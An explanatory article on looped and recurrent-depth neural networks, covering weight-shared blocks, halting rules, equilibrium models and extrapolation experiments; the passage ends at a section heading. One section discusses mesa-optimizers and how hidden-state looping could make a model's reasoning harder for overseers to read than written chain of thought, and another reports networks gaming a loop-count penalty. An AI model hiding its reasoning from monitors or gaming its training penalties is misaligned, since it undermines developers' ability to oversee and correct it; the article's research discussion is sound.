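# Looped and recurrent-depth neural networks: computing for longer at inference, and whether it hides internal optimization

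## What does it mean for a network to compute for longer at inference?

A looped neural network, or recurrent-depth network, runs its input through one block of layers several times, with the same weights each time, before it gives an output. Most networks instead run the input once through a fixed stack of different layers. Looping lets the same trained model do more or less computation on an input, depending on how many times it repeats the block. The Universal Transformer repeated a single layer in this way in 2018, and the idea has become much more prominent since large language models began to use it.

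### Layers, weights and the forward pass

A neural network transforms lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights in small steps over many examples to reduce the network's errors, and the weights normally stay fixed afterwards. Using the trained network on a new input is called inference. Running the input once through all the layers is a forward pass, and the numbers passed from layer to layer are the hidden state.

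Nearly all large language models use some version of the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the original model. Each layer then does two main things. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. Every token's vector produces a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of the other tokens, converts the match scores into proportions that add up to one, and takes the average of the values in those proportions:

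Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of a key, and softmax computes the proportions. In "the trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", attention can carry information about "trophy" to the position of "it". In the layer's other main step, a small feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. Each step adds its result to its input vector, so the hidden state builds up through the stack. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts another forward pass.

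The number of layers a transformer runs does not depend on the question. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents the forward pass as a short program whose main loop runs from the first layer to layer L, without checking whether the problem is finished. A transformer with 40 layers uses all 40 to produce the next token, whether the prompt asks for two plus two or the winning move in a difficult endgame. A longer prompt takes more arithmetic because there are more tokens to process, but the signal still passes through the same number of layers.

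### Three ways to spend more

The best-known way around this limit is to have the model write a chain of thought, which is the text it produces as working before its answer. In an example from Sebastian Raschka, a model has to find two numbers with sum 10 and product 21. It tries 5 and 5, gets a product of 25, then tries 3 and 7 and checks both conditions. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so the text works as a scratch pad, and a hard problem can get thousands of passes while an easy one gets ten. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) lists OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 among the models that scale up this way.

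Another way is to sample more answers. The developer runs the model on the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, then takes a majority vote or uses a scoring model to pick an answer. This helps considerably on complex reasoning, but *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) says it takes a prohibitive number of tokens when every sample is a long chain of thought.

A looped network does its extra computation before it outputs the next token, by passing the hidden state through the same layers again. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes written reasoning as horizontal and looping as vertical. Written reasoning extends the sequence and so uses up the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Looping adds depth at each position without using more of the window.

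According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), longer or repeated computation fits problems where a solution can improve step by step, and sampling fits problems where complete answers can be produced and compared. The survey also lists two drawbacks of step-by-step methods: early errors propagate, and too much depth can make results worse. A developer can combine all three approaches by having a looped language model write a chain of thought and sampling it fifty times.

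### Six layers, four loops

A looped network might apply the same block of six layers four times. In the notation of *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), the hidden state starts as the token vectors, h⁽⁰⁾, and each loop computes h⁽ʳ⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾), where f is the six-layer block. After four loops, the model computes its prediction from h⁽⁴⁾. The hidden state has passed through 24 layers, but the model stores the weights of only six.

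The figure of 24 is usually called the effective depth. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) defines this as the number of layers composed to make the network, whether or not those layers are distinct. A network with p ordinary layers and a q-layer block that runs n times has effective depth p + nq. The example has no layers outside the block, so its effective depth is 0 + 4 × 6 = 24.

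| Network | Layers of weights stored | Layers applied per token | Layers of attention cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers, one pass | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 layers, looped 4 times | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| 24 different layers | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The looped network therefore saves little besides weights. It does about as much arithmetic as a 24-layer untied network, in which every layer has its own weights, and takes about as long, since each loop must finish before the next can begin. The last column of the table concerns memory. While generating text, a transformer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The hidden state entering the block differs from loop to loop, so the keys and values differ too, and a standard looped model stores a separate set for each loop. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that this memory grows in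 proportion to the number of loops even though the weights do not. *Allocating Recurrent Compute in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes methods that avoid reloading the shared weights or overlap the work of different loops, so the resources used in practice can grow more slowly than the number of loops.

Real designs usually save fewer parameters than the example suggests, because they keep some ordinary layers at the start and end of the network. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), every model has two such layers at each end and 16 layer applications in the middle. A model that loops an eight-layer block twice has about 61 per cent of the parameters of an ordinary model of the same width. Looping a four-layer block four times reduces this to 41 per cent, and looping a two-layer block eight times reduces it to 31 per cent.

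Schwarzschild and colleagues found that, in small image classifiers, repeating a layer worked nearly as well as adding a new one. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a recurrent network with 12 million parameters and an effective depth of 15 was almost exactly as accurate as a 15-layer untied network with 31 million. This is good evidence that depth can matter apart from the number of weights. The result may not carry over to language models, which also have to store a great many facts.

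### Why the length of the chain matters

Suppose a hundred numbered boxes each contain a slip with the number of another box. The task is to start at box 7, follow the slips for 20 moves, and report the final box. The obvious method takes 20 steps, and extra helpers don't make it faster because each step needs the result of the one before. Computer scientists call such work serial, and its serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps.

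A transformer does many computations in parallel but few in sequence. One attention layer can follow one pointer, by matching a query for box 52 with the key of box 52 and fetching the value stored there. With the obvious method of following one pointer per layer, a six-layer network can make only six moves before it has to answer, which is too few to finish the task. If it loops through its layers four times, it applies 24 layers in sequence and can finish. It can also finish without looping if it writes down each box number in a chain of thought. Drawing forty samples doesn't help a network that answers directly, because each sample still comes from only six layers of sequential computation.

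The pointer task can be done in fewer steps, though. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a close relative of it, in which the model hops backwards through a sequence of letters, and proves that a transformer can make k hops in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, or six layers for 20 hops. The method is to double the distance covered in each round. The first round looks up where every box leads, and the second looks up where each of those destinations leads. This gives every box's two-step destination, and further rounds give its destination after four, eight and sixteen steps. The hundred helpers are useful here because they can do the lookups for different boxes at the same time. Small transformers learned this shortcut in training: four layers were enough for up to four hops, five layers for up to eight, and six layers for up to 16, the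 most the experiment included. So the number of steps in a person's method does not determine how much depth a network needs.

Other tasks probably have no such shortcut. Li and colleagues tested three that theorists conjecture to be inherently serial, including iterated squaring, which means repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. Without a chain of thought, their transformers either needed very many layers or failed. With a chain of thought, they succeeded above a small minimum depth. This agrees with theory, in which the number of layers limits how many serial steps a transformer can do in one pass. Writing out T steps raises that limit to T, which is enough to reproduce any logic circuit with T gates.

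Looping raises the same cap without writing out intermediate steps, so safety researchers have begun to measure opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation a model can do without passing through a human-readable step. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) bases its measure on circuit theory, where a circuit's depth is roughly the time it would take to run with a separate processor for every gate.

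### Calculating and recognising

A network might use a longer chain to search, as a chess player does when she calculates. She works out that if she takes the bishop, her opponent will recapture, which gives her rook the open file but exposes her king, so she pushes the pawn instead. Another player may well choose the same move at a glance, because thousands of earlier games have taught her what such positions call for.

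The first player is optimizing on the spot. Internal optimization is a computation inside a network that represents options, scores them against some criterion and uses the scores to choose or improve. The second player has something closer to an amortized policy, a learned direct mapping from situation to answer. The term "amortized" comes from accounting, and it applies here because training takes a lot of computation once and each later use takes little. The LessWrong post *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* illustrates the difference with chess. A search program needs only the rules and a great deal of computing time, while an amortized player would have to see millions of games. According to the post, people use both methods.

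Behaviour alone does not reveal whether a network is searching internally. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but does no searching, because its designer did the searching beforehand. They call a trained network that does its own searching a mesa-optimizer, and they worry that its internal criterion could match the training criterion on the training examples but differ from it elsewhere.

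Chess programs let us measure how much explicit calculation adds. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran the engine Leela Chess Zero with and without its tree search, a procedure outside the network that tries out sequences of moves. Choosing moves straight from the network's output, Leela rated 2292 in their tournament and solved 88.6 per cent of a set of puzzles. With 400 simulated lines of play per move, it rated 2858 and solved 99.6 per cent. They also trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict the judgements of the engine Stockfish, and it reached 2895 in online blitz against people without tree search. The label "grandmaster level" is generous because, as Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) observe in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, the same program rated only 2299 against other engines, and none of these networks has played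 at classical time controls. Still, a network with a fixed number of layers can clearly play strong chess without search.

A chess network that plays without search may still do more than recognise positions. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that Leela's transformers represent future best moves internally, which looks like calculation inside a single forward pass. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues guessed that a plain network good at chess would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. The searchless programs are consistent with that guess, but also with the view that enough heuristics add up to master play, so telling the two explanations apart requires examining the networks' internals.

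Hubinger and colleagues also offer a toy model of when training would favour one over the other. Suppose training has a budget P to spend on improving the network's choices, and the world contains N kinds of situation that each need a different response. Building an internal optimizer of strength x costs f(x), and the rest of the budget goes into ready-made responses, spread over all N situations. The total effort behind each response is then

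(P − f(x)) / N + x

As N grows, the precomputed share for each situation shrinks, while all of x is available in every situation. Varied problems should therefore favour calculation. Pressure to answer quickly should work against it, because calculation takes time at inference.

### Easier to learn, harder to see

Looping is relevant to internal optimization because a search repeats much the same calculation on one candidate after another. An untied network has to learn that step separately in every layer that performs it, whereas a looped network could learn it once and reuse it. Hubinger and colleagues expected recurrent networks to be more likely to become optimizers, and listed weight sharing and the ability to store intermediate results among the features that might contribute. The LessWrong post makes the converse argument, that a powerful internal optimizer is hard to build in a forward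 pass of fixed length with no recurrence. One commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture such an optimizer needs, and that the space of ordinary networks is very large. These arguments rest on plausibility, so experiments are needed to test whether looping makes it easier for a network to learn an iterative procedure such as search.

Looping may also make a model's procedure harder for people to see. When a model reasons in text, its developers can read the text. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, reports that OpenAI caught a model misbehaving during training this way, though he adds that the written notes are not a complete record of what happens inside. Between loops, a model passes on a hidden state, thousands of numbers per token with no agreed translation into words. The issue became a public dispute in September 2026, when *The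 Information* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth. Much of the disagreement is about how many unwritten steps looping allows in a row. Two loops of a 20-layer block allow no more than one pass through 40 different layers, while a hundred loops allow fifty times as many.

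## How does a looped network work, and how does it know when to stop?

A looped network needs a block that can take its own output as its next input, and a halting rule that sets the number of loops. The usual starting point for both is the Universal Transformer (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, *Universal Transformers*, 2018), which keeps a single copy of the transformer's attention and feed-forward steps and applies the pair repeatedly.

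### One loop, step by step

Let H⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ be the hidden state after t − 1 loops, a table with one row per token. Loop t computes

X = H⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ + P⁽ᵗ⁾

A = LayerNorm(X + Attention(X))

H⁽ᵗ⁾ = LayerNorm(A + Transition(A))

Attention and Transition are the transformer's attention and feed-forward steps, and LayerNorm rescales the vectors so that their numbers stay in a steady range.

P⁽ᵗ⁾ is the step signal, a table of fixed numbers. For token i and loop t, its even-numbered entries are

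sin(i / 10000^(2j/d)) + sin(t / 10000^(2j/d))

where d is the length of the vector and j counts along it. The odd-numbered entries use cosines. The first term marks the token's place in the text and the second marks the loop. Without the second term, the block would have only the hidden state to go on in working out how far the computation had got. With it, the same weights can behave differently in loop 1 and loop 5.

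### What the loop gained

Dehghani and colleagues compared their network with the ordinary transformer on small rule-based tasks and on language. In the string tasks, they trained on 40-digit strings and tested on 400-digit ones. The table gives results for a fixed number of loops.

| Task | Measure | Transformer | Universal Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a string | whole strings correct | 3% | 35% |
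| Reversing a string | whole strings correct | 6% | 46% |
| Adding integers | whole sums correct | 0% | 2% |
| bAbI, 20 kinds of question about short stories | average error | 22.1% | 0.47% |
| LAMBADA, guessing the last word of a passage | words correct | 0% | 17% |
| English to German translation | BLEU score | 28.0 | 28.9 |

The gain is large on the story questions and modest in translation, where the two networks had about the same number of parameters. On the string tasks, the loop may not explain all of the gain, because Dehghani and colleagues trained the Universal Transformer with randomized starting positions, which should also help with longer strings. The network still failed almost completely at addition on strings ten times the training length. An earlier looped design, the Neural GPU, scored 100 per cent on all three string tasks, but it was trained on examples specially ordered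 from easier to harder.

Comparing looped and untied networks at the same effective depth shows more clearly what weight sharing does. Schwarzschild and colleagues did this with image classifiers and then with mazes. They generated 60,000 mazes in each of three sizes and trained networks to mark the pixels on the best path, counting a maze as solved only if every pixel was right. At effective depths from 8 to 44, looped and untied networks scored almost the same. In one variant on the small mazes, the looped network solved 75.1 per cent at depth 8 and the untied one 75.6 per cent. At depth 20, they solved 95.2 and 95.0 per cent.

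Eight layers are enough for each output pixel to depend on the whole of a small maze, but accuracy kept rising past depth 20, so the wider area covered by extra layers doesn't fully explain the gains from depth. The looped and untied networks also progressed similarly on the way to an answer. Schwarzschild and colleagues took two networks that classify photographs, one looped and one untied, and trained simple classifiers on their hidden states after each of four loops or the matching groups of layers. The simple classifiers' test accuracy rose from 82.3 to 90.3 per cent in the looped network and from 81.6 to 90.6 per cent in the untied one.

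The experiments had two limits. Networks that used batch normalization, a rescaling step common in image models, needed a separate copy of that step for each loop, and every network ran as many loops in testing as in training. Under these conditions, sharing weights saved parameters without making the maze task easier or harder to learn. Any advantage for iterative procedures would have to appear elsewhere, such as on mazes larger than those in training.

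### In what sense it is "universal"

The Universal Transformer is named for Turing completeness, the ability to carry out any computation a general-purpose computer could, given enough time and memory. Dehghani and colleagues argue that, with numbers of finite precision, a transformer with a fixed stack of layers cannot be universal, because it has a fixed number of sequential steps. The Universal Transformer avoids this limit if the number of loops grows with the length of the input. They point out that if it skips the attention step, uses a convolution (a rule that combines each position with its neighbours) as its transition, and runs one loop per input symbol, it becomes a Neural GPU, which was already known to be universal.

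So a Universal Transformer with six loops, like a six-layer transformer, is not Turing-complete. An ordinary transformer can also become Turing-complete by writing out intermediate steps. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) proves this by constructing a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, with each output recording the machine's current state and symbol. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) notes that looping the layers and writing a chain of thought provide the same computational power. *LoopCoder-v2* describes a result by Giannou and colleagues that a constant number of layers in a loop can emulate a general-purpose computer, and can even run the training algorithm for another network.

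These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. The trained Universal Transformer, for example, scored only 2 per cent on long addition.

### Adding up to one

Two loops may be plenty for one input and too few for another. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed a halting rule that a network learns along with its task. The network gets one extra output, the halting unit, which produces a number between 0 and 1 after each loop:

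hₙ = σ(W·sₙ + b)

Here sₙ is the hidden state after loop n, W and b are learned weights, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The network keeps a running total of these values and stops at the first loop N where the total reaches 1 − ε. Graves set ε to 0.01, which allows a network to stop after a single loop.

The final output is a weighted average over all N loops. Each loop before the last has weight hₙ, and the last takes the remainder, R = 1 − (h₁ + … + h_{N−1}), so the weights add up to one. Suppose the halting unit produces 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5:

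| Loop | Halting unit | Running total | Weight under Graves's rule | Chance of stopping here under PonderNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.252 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.189 |

The total passes 0.99 in the fourth loop, so N is 4 and R is 0.2. (The last column belongs to a later rule, described below.)

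Without a penalty on looping, a network trained this way would loop for as long as possible, because more loops delay a possible error. Graves therefore added τ(N + R) to the training loss, where N + R is the ponder cost and τ is a time penalty. In the example, the ponder cost is 4.2.

The rule helped most where the network had to do sequential work on an input that arrived all at once. In one task, the network had to decide whether a list of 64 numbers contained an odd number of ones. A network without extra steps was wrong almost 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With a time penalty of 0.03 or less, the error fell below 5 per cent. Sorting error fell from about 12 per cent to 6, but the best networks used roughly nine times the computation. The rule helped little on Wikipedia text, though the network took more steps at the spaces between words, where the next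 character is hard to predict.

The Universal Transformer applies Graves's rule to each token separately. When one token halts, the network carries its state forward unchanged while the others continue. On the bAbI stories it averaged 2.3 loops per token when the answer depended on one fact, 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three. On LAMBADA the halting version averaged 8.2 loops and reached a perplexity of 142. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Versions fixed at 8 and 9 loops scored 202 and 239, so the benefit did not come only from running longer. In translation, learned halting made results slightly worse.

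### A probability of stopping

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, kept the halting unit but changed what its output means. Their λₙ is the probability of stopping at loop n, given that the network has not stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at loop n is then

pₙ = λₙ × (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₙ₋₁)

With the same four numbers as before, Graves's network always stops at loop 4, while PonderNet has a 19 per cent chance of going on to a fifth. At inference, PonderNet draws a random number after each loop to decide whether to stop, and outputs its current prediction when it does.

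The training loss changes as well:

L = Σ pₙ · (error of the prediction at loop n) + β · KL(p ‖ prior)

Graves's rule averages the predictions and scores the average, whereas PonderNet scores each loop's prediction and averages the scores, so any loop at which the network is likely to stop has to give a good answer by itself. The second term replaces the ponder cost with a KL divergence, which measures how far the stopping probabilities are from a prior, a preset distribution in which the chance of stopping is the same at each loop. A prior chance of 0.1 corresponds to an average of ten loops, so this setting is easier to interpret than τ.

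PonderNet was also less sensitive to its settings. On the odd-or-even task, Banino and colleagues found that Graves's rule worked for only a few values of τ, while PonderNet failed only when the prior implied about one loop. With a prior of ten loops, PonderNet settled at about three. They then trained on inputs with up to 48 non-zero numbers and tested on 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfect and raised its average to five loops, while Graves's rule stayed at chance. On bAbI, PonderNet and the Universal Transformer both solved all 20 tasks, with error rates too close to tell apart, but PonderNet took 1,658 steps and the Universal Transformer took 10,161.

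### Why learned halting is hard to train

One difficulty is that the number of loops is a whole number, while gradient-based training needs quantities that change smoothly. In the worked example, as h₃ rises from 0.4 toward 0.59, the ponder cost falls smoothly from 4.2 to about 4.01. When h₃ reaches 0.59, the running total hits 0.99 at the third loop, and the cost drops abruptly to 3.6. Graves ignored these jumps in training and reduced the remainder instead. *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017) plots the same kind of jump as a reason to prefer a probabilistic rule.

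Graves also tried penalizing networks for the expected number of loops, but they learned to keep that number low while running many loops. They set h₁ just below the threshold, kept the next values at zero, and stopped much later. Almost all the weight was on loop 1, so the expected number of loops was small. But the numbers in the final state were so large that this state still dominated the average.

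A second difficulty is that a network that always stops after two loops cannot learn whether a tenth would help. Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, trained a Universal Transformer with up to 18 loops on very hard sudokus. If b starts at zero, the halting unit starts near 0.5 and the network stops after two loops. Of ten runs that started this way, with the extra scratch vectors the design turned out to need, only four learned the task. Graves had recommended a positive b, which halts even sooner. Sapunov set b to −3 so that every run began with all 18 loops, and every run with 8 to 32 scratch vectors then solved about 57 per cent of the puzzles. In a single run that applied the ponder cost from the first step, the network still fell to 3.7 loops and solved 3.8 per cent. Phasing the ponder cost in over 20,000 steps kept the accuracy and cut the average from 17 loops to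 about 11.

Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) argue in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* that PonderNet's loss has another problem. The stopping probabilities determine both when the network exits and how much training each loop's prediction receives. If the halting unit gives loop 2 a high probability early in training, loop 5 gets little correction and may never become accurate enough to be worth the extra computation. They tested this on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations. They trained some networks with fixed weights on each loop's loss and no halting unit, then added a rule that stops the network when the best answer's score is far enough ahead of the second best. This reached 95 per cent accuracy with an average of 1.4 loops. Networks with learned halting needed 2.8 loops with a simple halting unit and 3.6 with a larger one, and neither reached 98 per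 cent.

To find the cause of the problem, they froze the trained networks and fitted new halting units to them. The new units worked well on the networks trained with fixed weights, but did no better than the originals on those trained with learned halting. So the halting unit could express a good rule, and the problem was in the hidden states that joint training had produced. Most of this evidence comes from small synthetic tasks. In the released looped language model Ouro, a trained exit gate and simple rules performed about equally well.

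### Solving for the end point

Some looped networks do not need a learned halt, because their hidden state settles by itself. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, noticed that in networks with shared weights each further layer tends to change the state less than the one before. They took this to its limit and defined the output as the fixed point, the state z* that satisfies

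z* = f(z*, x)

where f is the shared block and x is the input.

A simple example is a one-number network, f(z, x) = a·z + x, with a = 0.5 and x = 3. Starting from z = 0, the loops give 3, 4.5, 5.25, 5.625 and so on, approaching 6. Solving z = 0.5z + 3 gives 6 directly, without looping. The equation for a real network has no such simple solution, so Bai and colleagues used a numerical solver to find where f(z, x) − z is zero, which usually takes fewer steps than plain looping.

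Training is where the method saves most. The ordinary way of training a looped network stores the hidden state of every loop and works backwards through them all, so memory grows with the number of loops. At a fixed point, the equation itself gives the answer. Differentiating both sides of z* = f(z*, x) with respect to the weights θ and collecting terms gives

dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂θ

J is the matrix of how much each number in f's output changes with each number in z at the fixed point, and I is the identity matrix. In the toy network, J is 0.5 and ∂f/∂a is z*, which is 6, so dz*/da = 6 / (1 − 0.5) = 12. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.51 should therefore move the fixed point by about 0.12, and it does move from 6 to about 6.12. The calculation does not use 3, 4.5 or any other intermediate state.

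On WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, an equilibrium transformer reached a perplexity of 24.2, compared with 24.3 for a 16-layer untied transformer of similar size. It used 2.7 gigabytes of memory in training, compared with 8.5 for the untied transformer. However, it took 2.8 times as long to train and 1.8 times as long to run as an 18-layer transformer, and its solver needed more steps as training went on.

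The loop may never settle, even when the equation has a solution. If a in the toy network is 1.1, the solution is −30, but loops that start from zero run off towards infinity. Repeated application is sure to settle if f is contractive, meaning that it always brings any two states closer together. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, so *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (2021) adds a training penalty based on J. Sato's *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) still lists missing convergence guarantees and long computing times as the main obstacles. Its redesign guarantees convergence and runs up to 4.75 times faster on small photographs, with a minor loss of accuracy.

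Bai and colleagues feed the input x into the block on every pass. A contractive block has only one fixed point, so if x entered only at the start, every input would end in the same state. They also leave out the step signal, since a block that changes from loop to loop has no single equation to solve.

### Choosing between a count, a halt and convergence

| Design | What sets the number of loops | Training memory | Main weakness |
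|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed count | the developer | grows with the loops | easy and hard inputs get the same computation |
| Learned halt | a trained halting unit, up to a cap | grows with the cap | unstable training |
| Convergence | the change in the hidden state, up to a cap | constant, if training uses only the fixed point | slow, and may not settle |

A fixed loop count is the simplest to train and predicts best at the count used in training, but letting the count vary can improve accuracy. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) compares the two on school mathematics problems, using the looped language models Ouro, with its trained gate, and Huginn, with a convergence rule. In both models, choosing the number of loops for each token gave higher accuracy than a fixed count at the same average number of loops.

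If a looped network runs until its state converges, the number of loops can follow the difficulty of the input without a trained halting unit, because harder inputs can take longer to settle (*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, 2026). In *Solve the Loop* (2026), Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad stop when the change in one loop, divided by the size of the state, falls below a set tolerance. Their network makes a first guess with an ordinary transformer, then refines it to a fixed point. During training, the first guess moved so close to the fixed point that they could later remove the refinement with little loss. In effect, the transformer had learned to compute directly much of what the loop had been calculating.

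A looped network can settle on a wrong answer. Settling also isn't enough to identify what kind of procedure the block is running. Gradient descent repeats one update and stops changing where the gradient is zero, but a rule that only smooths its input also repeats one update until nothing changes.

Whether a network settles also depends on how it was trained. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained language models at a fixed five loops and then ran them for 64. Perplexity rose by more than 25 per cent when training had backpropagated through all five loops. It rose by at most 2 per cent when training had backpropagated through only the last two, because the model had learned states that further loops barely changed. Extra loops then do little harm, but they help on a bigger problem only if the hidden state keeps improving beyond the number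 of loops used in training.

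## Can a network trained on easy puzzles solve harder ones by running longer?

On a few kinds of puzzle, a network trained on easy examples can solve much harder ones by running longer. One looped network was trained only on 9 × 9 mazes, with at most 30 loops, and solved an 801 × 801 maze after 20,000 loops. This required two changes to the original design, because the first networks of this kind gave worse answers when they ran for too long. Later tests showed that the maze solver had learned a narrower method than its scores suggest.

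### Small puzzles in training, larger ones in testing

Looped and untied networks of equal depth did about equally well on mazes of the size they had seen in training. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) tested networks on puzzles harder than any in training and let the looped ones run for longer. All their networks were convolutional, so the same weights work on an input of any size. The shared block had four layers, with a few ordinary layers before and after it.

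The experiments used three puzzles. In prefix sums, the input is a string of bits, and the network must output 1 at each position where the number of ones so far is odd and 0 elsewhere. The input 1 0 0 1 0 1 should give 1 1 1 0 0 1. The training strings had 32 bits and the main test strings 40 or 44. In the maze task, the network trained on 50,000 mazes of 9 × 9 and had to mark the shortest path in mazes of 13 × 13, with every pixel right. In the chess task, it trained on 600,000 puzzles from the website Lichess with a difficulty rating below 1,385 and had to find the best move in harder ones.

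At equal depth, looping helped only a little. With 44 layers, the looped network solved 31 per cent of the 40-bit strings and the untied network 25 per cent. On the larger mazes, the figures were 30 and 23 per cent. Running extra loops helped much more, taking the prefix-sum networks above 90 per cent on longer strings. Maze networks trained with 20 loops solved about half of the larger mazes, and more than 70 per cent with five more loops. The gains in chess were modest.

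An untied network cannot run extra loops, but it can be built deeper, and that did not close the gap. Schwarzschild and colleagues tried untied networks of up to 528 layers on prefix sums. All of them fitted the training strings, but the best result was 53 per cent on 40-bit strings and 27 per cent on 44-bit strings. Extra loops also do more than let each position depend on bits further along the string, because an untied network with 68 layers has exactly the same reach as a looped one after 16 loops and still failed.

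The intermediate outputs look like steps in a procedure. On prefix sums, the network became confident about the earliest bits first, then later ones. In one maze, two candidate routes out of the start were visible after four loops, and the output was exactly right by the seventh, but a few pixels were wrong again at the ninth. The accuracy figures partly hide such late errors, because Schwarzschild and colleagues took each answer from the loop at which the network was most confident.

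### Why running longer made answers worse

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this failure overthinking. They trained the original design with 30 loops on 32-bit strings. Its accuracy on 48-bit strings peaked at 95 per cent after 42 loops and then fell. It solved no 512-bit strings, however long it ran. On chess puzzles, accuracy dropped sharply after about 70 loops.

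Two features of the design help explain this. The network received the puzzle only once, at the start, so its hidden state held the only copy. If each loop corrupts that copy slightly, the network is working from an inaccurate version of the puzzle after several hundred loops. The training loss also depended only on the answer after the last loop, so a network could score perfectly by reaching the right answer at loop 30, even if its state would move away from that answer if it ran for more loops.

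The second problem can cause overthinking by itself. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this with small looped transformers in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*. The networks had to follow a simple machine through 32 steps, using a table of its rules in the prompt. They received the whole prompt again at every loop, so they could not lose the puzzle. After training to have the final answer ready at loop 32, they were right every time at that loop, 61 per cent of the time at loop 33 and 22 per cent at loop 64.

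### Recall and the progressive loss

Bansal and colleagues made one change for each problem. The change they call recall feeds the input back in at every loop:

h⁽ⁿ⁾ = f([h⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾, x])

Here h⁽ⁿ⁾ is the hidden state after n loops, x is the original puzzle, and the square brackets mean that the two are concatenated to form the input to the shared block f. An extra layer shrinks the combined input back to the usual size. The network therefore has a clean copy of the maze in every loop, whatever happens to the hidden state.

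The other change is a training objective, the progressive loss. Let m be the largest number of loops in training, 30 in these experiments. For each batch of puzzles, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw a random number n from 0 to m − 1, and a random number k from 1 to m − n.
2. Run n loops without recording anything for training.
3. Treat the resulting hidden state as a fresh starting point, run k more loops, and measure the error of the answer. This error is L_prog.
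4. Separately, run all m loops from the start and measure the error. This is L_full.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce L = (1 − α) · L_full + α · L_prog.

The number α sets the balance. Bansal and colleagues used 1 for prefix sums, 0.5 for chess and only 0.01 for mazes.

A network could learn to gather information for 29 loops and write out the answer on the thirtieth, using its hidden state to count loops. The progressive loss discourages this. One batch might draw n = 12 and k = 5, so that the loss is computed at loop 17, and the next batch might compute it at loop 4 or loop 26. A network that answers only at loop 30 would score badly on all of these. The k loops recorded for backpropagation also start from a half-finished state, and the weights change only to improve on that state within those k loops. The rule that does best makes progress from whatever state it starts from, so it doesn't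 need to count loops.

The random starting point seems to matter. When Bansal and colleagues fixed n at zero, accuracy on 512-bit strings was 90 per cent instead of 97, though it varied considerably between training runs. To find out which part of the recipe mattered, Zhou and colleagues adapted it to their transformers in two versions, both of which graded answers at random loops. One version cut off the training signal at the random starting point, as Bansal and colleagues had done, and the other sent it back through every loop. With the cut, two of three networks never learned the task properly, and the third fell from 100 per cent to 27 per cent by loop 96. Without it, all three learned the task and kept 98 per cent of their answers at loop 64. On this task, then, stopping at unpredictable times taught the network to hold its answer. In the language models of Huang and colleagues, however,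 cutting the signal made the state steadier, so the cut's effect seems to depend on the network and the task.

### How far the extrapolation went

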